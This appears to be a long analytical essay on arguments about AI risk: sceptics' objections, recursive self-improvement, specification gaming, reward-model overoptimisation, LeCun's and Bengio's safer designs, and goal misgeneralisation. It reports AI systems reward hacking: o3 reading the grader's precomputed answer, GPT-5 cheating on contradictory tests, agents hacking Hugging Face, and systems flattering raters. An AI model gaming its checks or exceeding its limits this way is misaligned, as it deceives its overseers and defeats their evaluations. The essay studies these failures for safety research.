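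Many researchers still doubted in 2025 that current approaches would lead to AGI. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence surveyed its community for a report on the future of the field and had 475 respondents, two thirds of them mainly in academia (AAAI, 2025). According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. That figure may describe many fewer than 475 people, because respondents could choose which topics to answer questions on. Only about 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% answered those on robots and other embodied AI.

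Nothing since then has quite refuted the 76%, partly because the statement is hard to test. AGI has no agreed definition, and developers have added a great deal of reinforcement learning to their models, which one respondent might count as scaling and another as a new approach. More importantly, the answer has little bearing on the case for concern, which depends on capable agents arriving by some route, whether or not that route is scaling. If an idea is missing, they will be delayed until somebody finds it. Of the gaps that The Decoder lists from the report, the gap in long-term planning already looks much narrower, given what agents now do in a day of programming.

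By late 2026, therefore, AI is no longer decades from difficult intellectual work or limited to slight variations on a few demonstrations, as some had claimed. The rule about waiting no longer supports the sceptic either, because its condition has been met for many abilities. Sceptics can still make a narrower objection. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that a gap is growing between tasks whose success is easy to verify and open-ended ones. When they had frontier agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers.

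This makes sense given how developers train the models, since nobody can grade a choice of research question as easily as a computer can check a proof. It is only partly reassuring, because breaking into a computer network also has an easily verified result, and an AI system that was excellent at checkable tasks and mediocre at everything else could still be dangerous.

### LeCun's case against language models

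LeCun has argued for years that language models are the wrong kind of machine. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he described the *world model* he thinks they lack, which predicts how a possible action would change the present state of the world. A system with a world model can plan by running several sequences of actions through it, scoring each predicted result against an objective, and carrying out the best sequence. A language model instead produces one token after another, and it has learned mostly from text. LeCun thinks text leaves out most of what a child or a cat learns about the physical world by watching it and acting in it.

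He has also given a mathematical argument that language models should almost always fail at long tasks. Suppose that each token has a small probability *e* of introducing an error the answer cannot recover from, and that these errors are independent. The probability that an answer of *n* tokens avoids all such errors is then (1 − *e*)ⁿ. If *e* is one in a thousand, that probability is 37% for an answer of 1,000 tokens and about 1 in 22,000 for an answer of 10,000 tokens.

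The formula is correct, but its assumptions do not hold for present agents. An agent that writes a faulty line of code can run the program, read the error message and fix the line, so the error was recoverable. Agents often complete a day's worth of programming, which takes far more than 10,000 tokens. As for the missing world model, alignment researchers can grant that nobody knows how good a world model a network forms by predicting text, and answer that the danger depends on what the system can do. If it plans well enough to get through a long project, it makes little difference whether it plans the way LeCun recommends.

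LeCun has a stronger case about the physical world, where the forecasts of 2016 were, if anything, too optimistic. A system that can act only through a computer would find it harder to do without people. Even here, he disagrees with alignment researchers more about how AI will become capable and agent-like than about whether it will. He expects machines to reach human-level intelligence eventually, and his proposed design would pursue explicit objectives by planning, which makes it more of an agent than a chatbot is. He is confident that such a machine would be safe because designers would choose and constrain its objectives, a claim that belongs to the second step of the argument.

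### Slow adoption, and power as distinct from intelligence

The most developed objection now comes from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They accept that AI will become very capable but deny that this will give it much influence. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" is not meant to be dismissive.

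Their first argument is that inventing a method, building products with it and getting people to use them are separate processes, and that the last is slow. Electricity did little for productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, because factories gained little from it until their owners redesigned them around production lines. Adoption is even slower where mistakes are costly. One hospital tool for detecting sepsis looked accurate in its maker's tests but missed two thirds of cases in actual use. It had been trained partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which is often a sign that the doctor already suspected an infection.

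Narayanan and Kapoor's second point is that the danger comes from power, meaning the ability to change one's environment, rather than from intelligence. People today are far more powerful than their distant ancestors, with much the same brains, because they have better technology. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. For this to end in a loss of control, they say, capability must first turn into power, and the system must then use that power against people. Alignment researchers have mostly lost hope of preventing the first step and work on the second. Narayanan and Kapoor would instead keep the system from having that power. They also think it is wrong to compare AI with unaided people, because people will have AI to help them. They predict, for example, that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting elections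 or at persuading anyone to act against their own interests.

*AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, accepts several of the premises, including that benchmarks can mislead and that adoption is slow where safety matters. It still argues that AI may change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology did. This is a fair objection to the word "normal", but it doesn't refute the practical point that slow change would give people longer to notice faults.

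A more fundamental reply is that slow adoption protects people only from systems that do their damage after they are adopted. OpenAI was still testing the agents that hacked Hugging Face in July. Another is that the comparison with AI-assisted people assumes that the assistants don't have the wrong goals themselves. If they do, adding them may not help, and whether they would is the question in dispute. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that simpler, more trustworthy systems can watch the capable ones. Their analysis also leaves out military AI, although armies have more reason than most organisations to hand power to AI quickly.

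The evidence on adoption is mixed. The essay cites a study from August 2024 in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. Epoch AI, a research organisation, later checked 421 people's forecasts for 2025. Their median forecast for the best score on a very hard mathematics benchmark was 40%, close to the actual 40.7%. But they expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach combined revenues of $16 billion a year, and the real figure was $30.4 billion. Even this group, half of whom expected machines to be better than humans at every task by 2030, underestimated how quickly spending on AI would grow. This counts against slow adoption in general, but less against the claim that organisations will be slow to give AI authority over decisions where errors could do serious harm.

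Narayanan (2026) himself put a condition on the argument in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at ICML in July. He defended the framework "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", and gave AI that improves itself as an example.

### Whether capability brings goals

A system can be extremely capable without pursuing goals. A program that predicts the shapes of proteins does so better than any chemist, but nobody thinks it has goals. The tool view, one of the two clusters of belief that Field found in his survey, holds that advanced AI can stay like this. Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) develops this view in detail. It describes a world in which many separate services, each doing a bounded job, together provide superhuman ability at every task, with no single agent pursuing aims of its own.

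It takes little work to turn a capable tool into an agent. A language model trained only to predict text can already describe how to fix a bug in code. To make it an agent, a developer writes a short program that gives the model a task and a list of actions it may take, such as opening a file or running a command. The model proposes an action, and the program carries it out and adds the result to the text the model sees. This repeats until the model reports that it has finished. Developers then train the model on such tasks, and the attempts that earn rewards tend to be those in which the model kept going when something went wrong.

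They do this because agents are worth more. A tool that suggests each change to a program needs a programmer to read every suggestion, whereas an agent can work through the night without one. Gwern Branwen predicted this in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), arguing that agents would beat tools commercially and in ability, since they can decide what to look up and what to try next. Narayanan and Kapoor agree with much of this. If a person must approve every action, they write, the person either ends up approving actions without checking them or loses out to a less safe competitor. But they expect the market to limit how far companies loosen control, because poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business. They cite self-driving cars, where the cautious Waymo outlasted the more aggressive Cruise and Uber.

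That example is reassuring about visible failures. A crash is obvious and immediately damages the company's reputation. The market would do much less about an agent that performed its tasks well but had a goal its makers hadn't intended, because it would be a good product as long as it kept performing well.

The commercial argument shows that people will build agents, and by late 2026 they have, but it doesn't show that those agents have goals that carry over from one situation to another, which the concern about wrong goals depends on. Bensinger and colleagues at MIRI think such goals come with the ability to complete long, difficult projects, because a system has to keep finding ways around whatever blocks the outcome. In their view, a system that does this reliably has a goal in the only sense that matters, whatever is happening inside it and even if it has no feelings or wish to live.

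Sceptics can accept all of this for a single task. A coding agent pursues whatever outcome its instructions specify, and stops when the task ends. Similarly, a chess program pursues checkmate very effectively but pursues nothing outside the game. An agent that aims only to close one software ticket by this evening has little use for money or a data centre, so the fourth step of the argument would barely apply to it.

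The behavior of current agents gives some support to each position. They keep pursuing an assigned outcome through hours of setbacks, which would not be expected of a mere predictor of text. The Hugging Face incident suggests that they can also pursue it past limits their developers took for granted. If Lambert is right that those agents were attempting the task people had given them, the incident is evidence that they strongly pursued an assigned goal, but it provides little evidence about whether they had any goal of their own that would have persisted if the task had changed.

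The distinction may also become less reassuring as tasks get longer. An agent with a year to run a company's research programme would also be pursuing a goal it was given, but it would have plenty of use for money and data centres. Training also adjusts the same weights across thousands of different tasks, so anything that helps with nearly all of them, such as caring about the reward, could become a goal that the agent brings to each new task. The third step covers whether training does this. The first step requires only that agents exist, that they pursue outcomes competently, and that companies are giving them longer tasks. Narayanan and Kapoor had expected agents trained to maximise a single reward over long periods to be "more ineffective than they will be dangerous" in open-ended settings. Reward-trained agents have been effective at programming, but most programming work can be checked,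 and the prediction was about messier work.

### Self-improvement and the speed of progress

The speed of AI progress matters because the fifth step depends on how much time people have to find and correct faults. In May and June 2026, members of LEAP, a panel of AI experts, estimated the chance that by 2100 AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a median estimate of 2% if AI progressed slowly up to 2030, and 10% if it progressed rapidly. One reason members gave was that rapid progress leaves less time for policy and society to adapt. However, the rapid scenario also described much more capable machines, able to match or beat the best people at both mental and physical tasks, so speed alone may not explain the whole difference.

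Machine learning researchers have tended to expect AI to surpass people gradually. In the 2016 survey, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that machines would go from matching people at everything to being vastly better at all professions within two years, and a 50% chance within thirty years. On the slower timetable, people would live with human-level systems for decades before facing anything much stronger. Christiano and others who expect the gap to be months base this on *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI does the research that produces better AI.

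Such a loop can speed up or die away. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) works out when each happens, using elasticities, which measure the percentage change in one thing that follows from a 1% change in another. Better algorithms affect the rate at which researchers find further improvements in two ways. The direct effect is usually weak, because the easy ideas are found first. Better algorithms also make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds more improvements. The strength of this indirect effect is the product of the elasticities of its two steps. If the direct and indirect effects add up to more than 1, progress accelerates even without extra people or computing power, but if they add up to less than 1, it slows down unless somebody keeps adding more.

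Suppose, for illustration, that the direct effect is 0.3, a 1% improvement in algorithms makes AI 0.8% more capable, and a 1% gain in capability raises the rate of discovery by 0.5%. The total is 0.3 + (0.8 × 0.5) = 0.7, which is below 1, so the loop dies away. If AI became twice as useful to researchers, raising the 0.5 to 1, the total would be 1.1 and progress would accelerate. So the fact that AI helps with AI research does not by itself imply an explosion, and the lack of an explosion so far is only weak evidence against a later one.

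In a rough estimate of the situation in September, Cunningham and colleagues calculated that acceleration would sustain itself if a one-point rise on an index of AI capability made AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimated that, since coding agents appeared, a one-point rise had made it about 9% more productive, and they thought this effect had been increasing. They stress that both the data and the model are very uncertain, so the gap between 9% and 15% is unreliable.

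Sceptics think friction will keep the figure down. In *Lossy self-improvement*, published in Interconnects, Lambert expects AI to become central to AI development but progress to stay closer to linear than exponential, because adding more agents to a problem brings more repetition and waste. Narayanan compares AI development with programming, where many companies now have AI write nearly all their code but still need engineers and ship software only moderately faster. He expects people to keep doing the work between tasks, which nobody can specify well enough to hand over, and he welcomes this because it also lets them oversee the process.

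A closed loop with no people in it would remove that safeguard. Narayanan, one of the best-known critics of the alignment researchers' view, accepts this and considers such a loop a better target for regulation than the amount of computing power a developer uses. His position on this point is close to Christiano's, but they disagree about how likely the loop is to close and how soon.

Outsiders have only limited evidence about whether AI can build a successor better than itself. Conitzer, as an ordinary user, asked an AI system to train a language model from scratch, and it did so from a single prompt. When he asked it to improve the new model, it tried and evaluated various changes with some success. The new model was far weaker than the system that made it, as one would expect with so little computing power. The experiment shows that AI can carry out the routine steps of building a model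 by itself, but not that it can find the ideas needed to make a better successor.

AI companies can see more of this than outsiders can. Anthropic reports that AI is already speeding up AI development, though no system can yet design and build its own successor without people. The company says this step is not inevitable, but warns that it could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for. In Anthropic's published chart of how far AI has automated the company's work, the highest level was still at 0%. Narayanan takes that level to mean full autonomy on individual tasks, and predicts that even reaching 100% would not cause a sudden change.

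Anthropic also agrees with part of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about adoption. Conitzer points out that the company expects bottlenecks outside the laboratory to set the pace of change for most people, even if AI comes to build itself, because more intelligence cannot reveal what a drug does over decades of use. That may well be true of medicine, but slow change in hospitals would not give people more time to examine the AI systems inside the laboratory.

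Anthropic's figures also don't show how strong the loop is, because an engineer who ships eight times as much code doesn't necessarily make AI improve eight times as fast. Cunningham and colleagues add that progress in algorithms has so far depended on growth in computing power, which a shortage of electricity or capital could slow. They list figures that companies could publish to narrow the disagreement, including how fast their algorithms are improving and what share of technical advances comes from AI.

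## Whether designers can specify what they want

Companies are building agents that pursue outcomes competently, so it matters whether those are the outcomes people want. In 2014 Stuart Russell gave what has become the standard argument that a system can do great harm without malice, just because its objective leaves something out. If the objective depends on only some of the things the system can affect, the system will often push the others to extreme values, because it will sacrifice any amount of them for a little more of what the objective counts. If people care about one of the things left out, they may hate the result.

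### A small example

A hypothetical delivery company's planning system divides ten units of effort between speed, *x*, and safety, *s*. Either is worthless to the company without the other, so the true value of a plan is *x* times *s*, but the system's objective includes only *x*.

| Speed (all the objective counts) | Safety | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 16 |
| 4 | 6 | 24 |
| 5 | 5 | 25 |
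| 7 | 3 | 21 |
| 8 | 2 | 16 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

The company starts at (2, 8), slow and overcautious. Moving to (4, 6) doubles the score and raises the true value from 16 to 24. A weak optimiser that stops there because it can't find a faster plan leaves the company better off, but a strong optimiser continues to (10, 0), where the score is at its maximum and the true value is zero.

Much of machine learning takes place in the upper rows of this table. Researchers pick something they can measure, such as accuracy on a test set or clicks on a link, and when they improve it, the product usually improves too. But this experience doesn't show whether pushing the measure further would keep helping. Between *x* = 2 and *x* = 5, a company whose true value is *x* times *s* looks just like one for which faster is always better. True value starts to fall after *x* = 5, but anyone comparing the results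 with the starting point would still see an improvement at *x* = 7. Alignment researchers expect strong optimisers to behave differently because they can reach rows that weak ones never got to.

The example assumes a lot. If the true value were *x* plus *s*, it would be 10 in every row and the missing variable would do no harm. The budget is also fixed, so speed has to come at the expense of safety, whereas a better engineer can often improve both. Russell wrote only that systems will "often" go to extremes. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a post on the Alignment Forum, quotes his sentence and objects that the claim isn't immediately obvious. It is likely to be true of a system that drives some quantity to values that wouldn't occur naturally, but it might not be true of one that only has to reach a plausible value.

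Modest targets offer less protection than they seem to, though. Suppose a factory's system is scored on the probability that it makes exactly 100 widgets. It can nearly always raise that probability a little by buying spare machines, adding inspections or locking out people who might interrupt production. It may therefore take extreme measures even though it makes only 100 widgets.

### Why machine learning researchers were unimpressed

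Richard Ngo, an alignment researcher, set out the other side's case in late 2020. He was arguing with Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, in the comments on *Critical Review of The Precipice*, an Effective Altruism Forum essay about Toby Ord's book on existential risk. Ngo imagined asking a top machine learning researcher, five years earlier, why they rejected the public arguments for AI risk, such as the one about an AI system that is told to make paperclips and turns everything it can reach into paperclips. The researcher would have called this dumb, because people train AI systems by rewarding them for doing things people like, and nobody would offer unlimited reward for unlimited paperclips. The researcher would have added that if written objectives do cause trouble, people can label examples of what they want and let the system learn from those.

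Ngo thought these would have been correct rebuttals to the arguments then in public. He added that such a researcher might see no need to explain why giving a system the right intentions should be easy, because it is the default assumption. People train a system, and if it doesn't do what they want, they train it better. (This is Ngo's guess at what somebody would have said, but some of Gates's interviewees did reply that nobody would design a loss function that way.)

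The appeal to better training is a strong reply to the delivery example, because real engineers revise their objectives, while the example assumes that somebody writes one down and never looks at it again. When vans begin to crash, engineers add safety to the objective, and if the system then maximises *x* times *s*, it settles at (5, 5) and stays there. The boat that went round in circles was the same kind of failure, and OpenAI lost only a few hours of simulated racing. Almost every engineering discipline has learned its requirements from failures, and nobody concludes from this that bridges can't be specified. But the method depends on people noticing the failure and surviving it, and the table shows that the decline can go unnoticed for some time. The fifth step is about whether they would notice.

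Capping the reward helps less. Suppose the company gives nothing extra for speed above 6. The system then gains nothing by going beyond (6, 4), which is worth 24, but it could still choose (10, 0), which earns the same score. If traffic makes deliveries unreliable, aiming for 8 or 9 also makes the system more likely to reach 6. A cap works well when the designers also give the system a reason to leave everything else alone.

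Shah's defence of Russell was narrower than the machine learning researcher in Ngo's account might have expected. He held that if people trained a perfect optimiser in the real world on a fixed, formal specification, an existential catastrophe would almost certainly follow. He wanted a better argument for safety than the imperfection of present optimisers, especially since future ones will presumably be better. Ngo agreed that perfect optimisers are pathological but said nobody will train anything remotely like one. He compared the argument to a warning that people should stop building bigger bombs because a big enough bomb would collapse into a black hole. Shah answered that if he knew this was true but didn't know at what size it would happen, he would take it as a reason to stop, or to find out how to build bombs that don't collapse.

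Ngo and Shah then found that they meant different things by optimisation. Ngo pointed out that the algorithms that train neural networks are already far better than people at finding good weights, and that they could improve many times over without turning an image classifier into a malicious superintelligence. A classifier trained on a small set of pictures will memorise them long before it learns that engineers exist and can be deceived. Shah had meant the finished system's ability to pursue goals, however it acquired that ability. Ngo's example shows that a fixed objective and a powerful training algorithm aren't enough to produce a dangerous system. The system also needs knowledge of the world and probably a lot of interaction with it, which modern agents have but image classifiers don't.

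Shah and Ngo still disagreed about the purpose of Russell's argument. Shah thought it showed that somebody has to change how people build AI. He did not offer it as a prediction, and he estimated the chance that AI systems would permanently usurp humanity within a century at about 8%. Ngo replied that everyone would die if humanity forgot to eat in 2021, which is also true but doesn't mean that anyone needs to work on preventing it. Shah answered that eating requires no new ideas, whereas nobody in AI knew how to fix the problem he had described.

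Shah was fairly hopeful about this step. He liked indirect specifications, in which developers train a system to follow instructions or to help a person whose preferences it must learn, instead of writing the preferences down. He expected researchers to do much of this work anyway, and he was more worried that a system with a good objective would generalise badly, which is the third step. He also predicted that AI would soon work well in areas without a clear measure of success, and added in March 2023 that systems like ChatGPT had proved him right.

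That success is the best evidence for the machine learning side. People who rate a chatbot's answers can convey tact, relevance and many other qualities they couldn't put into a formula. But hand-written objectives came back soon afterwards. The automatic tests that grade an agent's programming are fixed rules that a computer applies literally, and unlike earlier systems trained on such rules, the agent has learned a great deal about the world.

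### Learning the objective from people

Human ratings don't remove the specification problem so much as move it into the second network in RLHF, the *reward model*, which gives each answer a number, *r*. Its developers usually train it so that the probability of a person preferring answer A to answer B is

1 / (1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B)).

If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. An answer that leads by 1 has a 73% chance, and one that leads by 3 has a 95% chance. Training adjusts the network until these probabilities fit the recorded choices.

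The reward model learns what raters approve of. If raters can't check a medical claim, they may prefer the answer that sounds confident, so a system can earn reward by sounding confident. Yoshua Bengio told Rob Wiblin in an April 2026 interview that current training teaches AI to please people when it should teach honesty. The reward model also only approximates raters' approval, because it is fitted to a limited number of comparisons. A system that searches hard for high-scoring answers will find some that the reward model scores highly by mistake.

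Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Asking people about every answer would have been too expensive, so they let a large reward model stand in for human judgement and called its scores "gold". Smaller reward models learned from its choices. The team then optimised a language model against one of these smaller proxies and kept checking the gold score. They measured how far the language model had moved, *d*, as the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Two formulas fitted the gold score, measured as the gain over the starting model:

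- for *best-of-n*, which samples *n* answers and keeps the one the proxy likes most, *d*(α − β*d*)
- for reinforcement learning, *d*(α − β log *d*)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy and the method, so they differ between the two lines. Roughly, α is how well the proxy works at first and β is how quickly exploiting its errors reduces the gain. With α = 10 and β = 1, the best-of-*n* formula is the same as the one for true value in the delivery example, *x*(10 − *x*). For best-of-*n*, the gain peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and would fall to zero at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, it peaks at *d* = e^(α/β − 1) and would fall to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. The proxy's own score keeps rising past the peak, so nobody could find the peak by watching that score.

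Best-of-*n* is a weak optimiser, and reinforcement learning can move a model much further. The divergence for best-of-*n* is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. Distance is the square root of this, so it is about 1.35 for the best of 16 answers and only 2.43 for the best of 1,000. Someone who used best-of-*n* with moderate *n* might never see over-optimisation.

Both camps can find support in these curves. The curves are smooth, with no sudden collapse, and larger reward models trained on more comparisons did better, so a developer can invest in a better reward model and stop optimizing early. But the experimenters knew where to stop because they had the gold score. With a real system, the gold score is what people would think after careful reflection, which is expensive to collect and may be impossible to get when the work is too difficult for them to judge.

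### Reward hacking in capable models

By 2025, reward hacking was appearing in the strongest commercial models. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, found in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 reward hacked in about 30% of attempts at a set of AI research tasks, but in under 1% of attempts at a larger, more varied set of software tasks. The rate was probably higher on the research tasks because the model could see the whole scoring program. In one case, o3 had to write a faster program but instead searched the computer's memory for the answer the grader had already calculated. When METR asked o3 ten times whether behaviour like this fitted what the user wanted, its answer was no every time.

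In *ImpossibleBench* (2025), Ziqian Zhong, Aditi Raghunathan and Nicholas Carlini made cheating easier to count by altering the tests in programming tasks to contradict the written instructions. An agent can pass these tests only by cheating, which here means violating the instructions. On one version, GPT-5 passed 76% of the time.

Developers have since replaced both of these models, and the rates ranged from under 1% to 76% depending on the task, so they don't establish a general rate of cheating. The o3 result does show that a model can understand what people want without acting on it. When asked, o3 correctly answered that nobody wanted a fake speed record, but its training had rewarded passing tests. Better understanding of people is therefore not enough to make misspecification fade, though it was natural to hope it would be.

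A sceptic can fairly say that these are bugs in the tests. Developers can stop that hack by hiding the scoring program and repairing the test, and a falsified timing result is only a nuisance. But a better optimiser finds more holes, and may find ones its developers can't recognise. The evidence for the second step of the argument is now strong. Capable systems do exploit objectives that differ from what their designers wanted, in ordinary work as well as in boat-racing games. How much damage would follow depends on the later steps.

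### LeCun's objectives with guardrails

Yann LeCun proposes *objective-driven AI* rather than patching language models. It adds guardrails to the planner with a world model that he described in 2022. Guardrails are further conditions on a plan's predicted results, and the system can't choose a plan that would break one.

LeCun explained the advantage at a workshop in Montreal in February 2026, according to an attendee's notes, *World Modeling Workshop 2026* (2026). He said that developers make language models safe by further training, but some prompt will always get around that training. A planning system's guardrails apply every time it chooses what to do, he argued, so no prompt can bypass them. He calls this "safe by construction".

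If the delivery company adds a guardrail that safety must be at least 4, the system picks (6, 4), worth 24, which is almost the best plan available. If the guardrail is only 1, it picks (9, 1), worth 9. An optimiser goes right up to any limit it meets, so the designers need to set each limit at the right level. They also need a guardrail for everything that matters, because Russell's argument applies to whatever the guardrails leave out. Suppose the drivers' rest, *r*, matters as well, so that true value is *x* times *s* times *r*, and the company has a guardrail of 3 for safety but none for rest. The best-scoring plan is then 7 units of speed, 3 of safety and no rest, which is worth nothing.

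LeCun would presumably say that designers can add rest to the list once they see tired drivers, as they would with any other machine. His design does make this easier than with a language model, because the conditions are explicit and readable. Reading them is less help with a second weakness, which is that the guardrail acts on *predicted* results and so is only as good as the world model. A planner that searches through enough plans will tend to find those whose dangers the model has missed. This is the same problem as in best-of-*n*, with the world model as the proxy.

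Another speaker in Montreal, Shuran Song, had run into reward hacking while training robots inside a learned world model. Her team gave separate rewards for picking up an object, lifting it and placing it, and the system kept collecting the reward for picking it up instead of moving on to the next step. *World Modeling Workshop 2026* also records her saying that predicted outcomes sometimes differ from real ones because friction and force don't show up on video, though new data from the real robot helped with this. Neither problem is fatal, but one would expect both in an early objective-driven machine.

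### Bengio's Scientist AI

Bengio wants AI that understands the world without having goals of its own. His model is the laws of physics. A very good simulation of them would predict that a bridge will fall without caring whether it does. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, he and his co-authors introduced *Scientist AI*, a proposed system that explains events and gives probabilities. They suggested that it could help human scientists, check the actions that less trustworthy agents propose, and help people build still more capable AI safely.

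*Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (Bengio, 2025) describes a system that would train on much the same data as a language model, after a "truthification pipeline" had rewritten each statement in one of two forms. The pipeline presents a proven theorem as a fact, but records a tweet claiming that the earth is flat only as something somebody wrote. The system then has to explain why people write what they do, and one possible explanation is that the statement is true. A user can later ask a question in the factual form to get the system's own estimate, whereas a language model might give what a person would typically say.

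Bengio claims that, with enough data and computing power, such a system would not lie when it is highly confident, though it might answer "unknown" to a question it could have worked out. That is tolerable for safety because a guardrail can block any action the system doesn't confidently rate as safe. Predictions of harm are not yet true or false, so the user would instead ask a question that has a definite answer, such as whether the probability of harm lies between 0.9 and 0.95.

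Bengio thinks it extremely unlikely that a predictor would acquire goals by accident and start biasing its predictions to achieve them. He compares this to winning a game of Go by playing at random. If one move in a hundred is good enough, a player who picks 100 moves at random has a 10⁻²⁰⁰ chance of playing a winning game. He argues that steering the world through biased predictions would likewise take a long run of well-chosen errors, so only a tiny fraction of possible predictors would do it.

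The counting argument proves too little on its own. Only a tiny fraction of possible networks play good Go, yet training finds them easily because it rewards winning. Bengio's case therefore depends on his other condition, that nothing in training should reward a prediction for its *effects*. The system would learn from a fixed record of the past, without acting on the world and observing the results, and the training calculation would treat the system's predictions as outside events. If developers can keep to that, steering brings no reward and the counting argument has some force. Bengio admits that he can't entirely rule out another failure, in which the system's internal meaning for a phrase drifts away from the ordinary one.

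A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* called the direction promising but thought the paper drew too sharp a line between agents and non-agents, and expected basically all of its safety measures to fail at superhuman ability. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* objects that a system that only observes can't learn what causes what. For example, ice cream sales and drownings rise together, but no amount of data on the two can show that banning ice cream would save nobody, unless someone adds assumptions about causes or runs an experiment. The post seems to conclude too much from this, because the system's data would include reports of past experiments, and people could run new ones that it suggests. It might still learn more slowly than an agent that could run its own experiments.

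### Whether AI should have goals

Bengio and LeCun disagreed publicly about the two designs in February 2026, after Bengio spoke at the AI Impact Summit in Delhi. LeCun replied in a Facebook post, which the blog post *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026) reproduces. By LeCun's account, Bengio had said that AI should make predictions without any goal, because goals would give it drives and desires. LeCun disagreed with "the whole premise", arguing that no system can do anything useful without an objective. He recommended instead giving AI systems goals and building them so that they can do nothing except fulfil those goals within their guardrails.

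Some of this disagreement is over the meaning of "objective". A weather model has a training objective, which is to reduce its errors, and it is very useful, but it has no goal for the weather. Scientist AI would be the same. If LeCun means a training objective, Bengio's proposal already includes one, and if he means a goal, the weather model shows that a system can be useful without one. LeCun has a stronger argument if he means that people want machines that take actions, which a pure predictor can't do.

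Bengio has largely accepted that point. He told Wiblin two months later that the way he had been presenting the idea "could have been better". In his plan, the first stage is a predictor without goals, which can be used to check other companies' agents. In the next stage, developers would turn the predictor into an agent by asking it how likely each possible action is to achieve the user's goal and a safety goal. The agent would act on the answers.

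Bengio's design is close to what LeCun proposes. In both, the system predicts the results of an action, compares them with an explicitly stated goal, and applies a separate safety test. The two men also agree that language models are intrinsically unsafe, partly because they imitate people. LeCun thinks these models have no objectives and merely emulate the people who wrote their training text, but Bengio thinks that text and reinforcement learning have given them goals nobody chose.

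The main difference between LeCun and Bengio is that LeCun trusts the architecture and expects designers to get the objectives and guardrails right, much as they do for other machines, while Bengio thinks the predictor itself could be dishonest unless its training rules that out. Bengio has spent most of his effort on this problem. But an agent that picks the action with the best predicted outcome will also, in effect, search for the predictor's mistakes. Bengio acknowledged this in his 2025 talk, saying that developers would have to stop agents from exploiting weaknesses in the guardrail and that he had plans for how to do so.

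Neither design specifies what the safety goal should be. According to The Decoder, LeCun thinks that how well a machine's morality is aligned will depend on how humans define its goals and guardrails. Bengio wants society to choose the red lines, preferably democratically. The goal may be easier to write in Bengio's design, because a system that understands language could interpret "don't cause serious harm", whereas a formula would have to list every kind of harm. But a great deal would then depend on how the system interprets that instruction.

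Both approaches are also short of money and time. LawZero, the nonprofit Bengio founded to build Scientist AI, had raised about $35 million by April 2026, and building a version that matches the leading models would cost billions. Meanwhile, companies are selling agents that have no separate component where a designer can specify a goal, so their goals are whatever training produced.

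## Whether training instils the goal that was specified

Even if designers wrote an objective that rewards exactly what they want, they couldn't be sure that training would produce a system with that goal. Two goals that lead to the same behaviour in every training situation earn the same score, so the system could learn either.

Ajeya Cotra illustrated this with an invented category in a guest post for the blog Cold Takes. A person is shown several red objects of the same shape and told that they are all "thneebs". They must then pick the thneeb from two new objects, one with the same shape in a different colour and one that is red but has a different shape. Most people choose by shape. Cotra writes that neural networks usually choose by colour, and that this is not a logical error because the examples fit both rules. The ambiguity matters more in an agent than in an image classifier, because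 it can affect which outcome the agent works towards.

### The agent that ran past the coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues gave the first experimental demonstration in agents in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021, published at ICML 2022). They used CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. The agent earned points only for reaching the coin, so the objective was exactly right for designers who wanted the coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still ran and jumped competently to the right-hand end and generally ignored the coin.

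An agent's success rate may not show whether it learned the specified goal. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later replication, an agent trained on 100,000 generated levels got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels. A script that chose at random among three ways of moving right got the coin 55.50% of the time, because the coin was often in its path. The small difference could come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava, rather than from having partly learned to pursue coins.

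Langosco and colleagues distinguish goal misgeneralisation from an ordinary failure, in which an agent in new surroundings does nothing sensible. Their formal definition compares two probabilities of the path τ that an agent takes. The first, p_agent(τ), is the probability of that path if the agent is pursuing some goal, averaged over the possible goals. The second, p_device(τ), is the probability if the agent is a device following some fixed policy, averaged over the possible policies. Goal misgeneralisation occurs if the agent earns little of the intended reward and p_agent(τ) is, on average, larger than p_device(τ). Both averages depend on the prior weight given to each goal and policy, so two people could watch an agent always go right and disagree about whether it is pursuing a goal or following a habit.

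A mainstream researcher can point out that the repair was easy. When just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins, the agents were much better at going for the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah et al., 2022) repeated the experiment and found that scattering the training coins over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. Both results support the reply that if a system does the wrong thing, people can train it better.

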